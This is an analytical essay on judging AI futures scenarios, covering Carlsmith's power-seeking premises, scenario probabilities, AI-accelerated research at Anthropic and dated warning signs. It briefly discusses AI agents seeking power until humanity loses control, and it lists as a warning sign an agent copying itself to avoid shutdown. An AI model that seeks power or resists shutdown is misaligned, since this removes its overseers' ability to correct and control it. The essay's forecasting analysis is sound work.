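### Who has to explain what

People who worry about AI often say that a calm outcome needs a special explanation. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that only the disastrous ending of *AI 2027* is realistic and that the hopeful one contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

Sceptics answer that catastrophe also requires many steps. The best-known list is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously. He broke the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

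| Premise, by 2070 | Chance |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI agents that plan and have advanced skills | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Agents that would never seek power against their owners' wishes are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some flawed agents seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
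| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the abuse of such lists the "multiple-stage fallacy". An author can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because few people will assign any stage a 98 percent chance. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. With even odds at each stage, his overall chance came to about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, and his success at each stage was a reason to expect success at the next.

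The number of stages therefore can't settle who has to explain what. A survival story with six conditions, each given an 85 percent chance, implies a 62 percent chance of catastrophe, while Carlsmith's list implies 5 percent, and nobody can consistently believe both. To match Carlsmith's 5 percent, each of the six conditions would need a chance of about 99 percent. A useful check is to write both chains, multiply each one out and see whether the totals add up to 100 percent. If they don't, the author needs to re-examine the individual steps.

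Carlsmith's argument also addresses only catastrophe, since none of his six premises concerns whether growth stays slow. Slow growth needs its own explanation, and a longer scenario needs a stronger one, because history is weaker evidence for steady growth over longer periods.

### Whether to state a probability

Climate researchers debated whether scenarios should come with probabilities after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 without saying which were likelier. In *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that people who plan with scenarios need some idea of how likely they are, and will guess if the scenario writers don't supply one. Detailed storylines make the guesses worse, because readers overestimate the likelihood of the futures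 described and overlook others. Morgan and Keith wanted experts to put probabilities on ranges of simple quantities instead.

Many scenario planners refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Weather forecasters can base probabilities on thousands of past forecasts, but the next thirty years of politics will happen only once. Stating a probability also tempts planners to prepare for the most likely scenario and ignore the others. Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin, in *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning* (2014), are also wary of judging scenarios by plausibility, since people tend to find plausible whatever they already expect. They suggest that some of a scenario's value comes from making its users uncomfortable.

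By that test, the same calm scenario may be more useful to one reader than to another. It could comfort a minister who wants to put off decisions about AI but unsettle a laboratory whose plans assume superintelligence in 2028.

Sarma and colleagues mostly side with the planners, and add that a probability alone is of little use to officials. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different investment plan or treaty.

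The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the objection to probabilities is mainly an objection to assigning them to stories. The worked scenario could describe the payments outage without a probability and still give one for growth averaging less than 6.1 percent a year from 2030 to 2035, assuming AI of the kind described. Readers could check that forecast in 2035, whether or not the outage had happened.

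### Removing brakes from the worked scenario

If only the rules, the displaced workers' low productivity or slow adoption fails in the worked scenario, average growth stays below 6.1 percent a year, the line for rapid transformation. Removing two of these brakes at a time shows more:

| Brakes removed | Average growth, 2030–35 |
|---|---|
| Reserved work, and displaced workers' low productivity | 5.4% |
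| Reserved work, and slow adoption | 6.7% |
| Displaced workers' low productivity, and slow adoption | 6.9% |

Slow adoption is therefore the most important of the three, because it is enough on its own to keep growth below the line. Without it, both of the others must hold. If each has an independent 85 percent chance of holding, the group has about a 96 percent chance of keeping growth below the line.

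Other assumptions have no backup. Better robots alone would push growth to 6.3 percent, and enough extra investment to double AI's contribution would bring it to about 6.1 percent, right at the scenario's limit. The scenario also needs AI research to keep slowing down and people to stay in control. If the assumptions about robots, investment and research each have an 85 percent chance of holding, and people have a 99 percent chance of staying in control in each of five years, the scenario has a chance of about 58 percent. The 85 percent figures are placeholders, but the author can use the exercise to decide where to look for evidence. Another argument about licensing rules would add almost nothing to the scenario's probability, while a good argument about robots could add up to 10 percentage points.

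The next test is to make the AI one step better. If it can do all cognitive work at a hundredth of a professional's cost, average growth rises only to 4.4 percent. This small rise is weak evidence that the scenario is robust, because the calculation leaves every brake on growth unchanged and a better AI would probably weaken some of them. If it also brings capable robots, and firms adopt it as fast as they were starting to use AI in 2025–26, growth averages about 12 percent. An author who raises capability has to check whether the better AI could remove each brake.

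Shocks such as wars, terrorist attacks and sudden tariffs on chips are also worth adding. The MIRI essay points out that a story built by choosing the most plausible next step leaves them out because each is unlikely, even though some of them are almost certain to happen. It argues that such events can slow AI much more than they can speed it up. That favours scenarios with slow growth, but the shocks can do serious harm themselves. For example, a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might keep AI from transforming the economy by causing a different disaster.

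### Starting in late 2026

A scenario that opens in 2030 can be implausible because of what must happen before then. The worked scenario needs AI that works alone for a month, about 167 working hours, as reliably as a good professional. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR found in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80 percent success. Reaching 167 hours takes nearly six more doublings. AI would get there in the spring of 2028 at the recent pace of 4.2 months per doubling, or in late 2029 at the older pace of seven months. The 2030 opening fits only the older pace, and only for software tasks.

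The worked scenario's assumptions about adoption fit the evidence better. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI handled 1.4 percent of paid work in mid-2026, or about 0.8 percent of the economy by value. For that 0.8 percent to reach 2.4 percent by 2030, as the scenario assumes, the odds of using AI for permitted work have to grow about 1.4-fold a year, which is also the rate the scenario assumes after 2030. But in some of that use, AI only helps a worker instead of doing the work itself. If that is true of half of it, the odds have to grow about 1.7-fold a year until 2030 and then suddenly slow to 1.4-fold.

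The assumption about AI research is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. In August Anthropic judged that AI had probably not doubled the speed of the company's research. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI rather than to more computing power for training, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

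Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the research loop sustains itself if research effort doubles within about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop has passed that threshold if the internal model is less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, the staff's reports are accurate, and research effort has grown as much as staff productivity. The last two conditions are unlikely to hold exactly, because the reports came from informal polls and interviews, and more productive staff still have to wait for experiments.

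Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the estimate as a reason to expect an intelligence explosion soon. They think that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

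There are reasons to wait before discarding the calm scenario. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

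In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research work than on tests. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam's data come from actual work, which matters more for the economy, while METR's result concerns the laboratory where the loop would start.

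An author writing after November 2026 has to begin with a research loop that roughly doubled Anthropic's pace and explain why the speedup faded by 2030. Experiments might have run short of chips, or the easiest improvements might have run out. Either explanation is possible, but the author has to argue for it.

### Signs with dates

The worked scenario already names events that would end it, but a test also needs dates. Sarma and colleagues list five areas for planners to watch: reasoning on new problems, automation of AI research, economic use, investment in computing, and abilities that threaten security. The table applies them to the worked scenario and adds robots, because the scenario depends on them more than on almost anything else. The thresholds are illustrative.

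| Area | What would count against the worked scenario | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | AI learns most unfamiliar office jobs within a week, as well as a good new employee | End of 2030 |
| AI research | Software efficiency has doubled five or more times since the start of 2030 | End of 2032 |
| Economic use | AI does over 30 percent of the cognitive work it is allowed to do | Start of 2033 |
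| Computing | The world's AI computing capacity still triples in a year | End of 2030 |
| Security | An agent outside a test copies itself to avoid being shut down | Every year |
| Robots | Robots do varied building work for less than builders' wages | End of 2032 |

The figure for economic use falls between two projections for the start of 2033. AI would do 23 percent of that work at the worked scenario's own rate and 33 percent at the pace of 2025–26. Measuring that share will take better statistics than the Census Bureau gets by asking whether a firm used AI at all.

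The end of 2027 gives an earlier test. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will by then be doing research without people, and the worked scenario's assumption that the loop fades will be in serious doubt two years before the story starts. If they are wrong, the scenario gains some support, but a loop that takes until 2029 would still undermine it.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such signs as tripwires that trigger a response by themselves. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that people expected to stay hard for years, and no single achievement changed policy much. People argue about what each one means. Still, an author who lists the signs in advance is committed to reopening the question when one appears.

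*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is a good example of how to test a scenario. It grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would overturn each verdict. It rates three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

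### How earlier forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It found that measured quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace overall, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, reached 74.5 percent by mid-2025, below the 85 percent the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the predicted 18 billion. AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule, mainly because the project had overestimated how much AI was contributing at the start.

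The 65 percent figure depends on the method of averaging. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 percent and the median 84, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category. In July it revised the estimate to about 75 percent, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts it at 70 to 90 percent. These are good results for such a detailed scenario, though the group graded its own predictions. But 2025 was the easiest year to predict, and the distinctive claim of *AI 2027*, a leap to superintelligence within months, can't be checked yet because it concerns a later year.

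The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. Their dates moved later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, he gave a 50 percent chance that an AI would outdo the best human researchers before 2029. METR's November report then implied a speed-up that even his forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance. The changes show that these forecasters respond to evidence, but their dates could easily move again.

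Expert panels have more often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this score was five problems out of 15, only two more than the leading models had solved between them. But the same panel's forecasts for longer tasks were also low. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview had nearly reached that level before the survey closed.

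Todd finds the same pattern in mathematics and revenue. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. An AI apparently solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm the solution. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but it passed 100 billion by July.

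*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a 2025 survey in which forecasters were about right on benchmarks overall but underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. They expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best system scored 81 percent.

Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. This doesn't favour a calm scenario, because Todd expected the same and still thinks AGI by 2030 is quite possible. Forecasts of AI use at work are a better test of slow adoption. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. This small error counts against the calm scenario.

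Accuracy over one or two years is also weak evidence of accuracy over twenty. Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of AI's economic impact among the least reliable signals available. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts did no better than anyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has already revised its forecasts of AI's effects in 2040, which can't be checked until then. In spring 2026 its experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity by 2040, and another 35 percent that it would matter more. Superforecasters' average expectation had risen about twice as much as the experts' in nine months.
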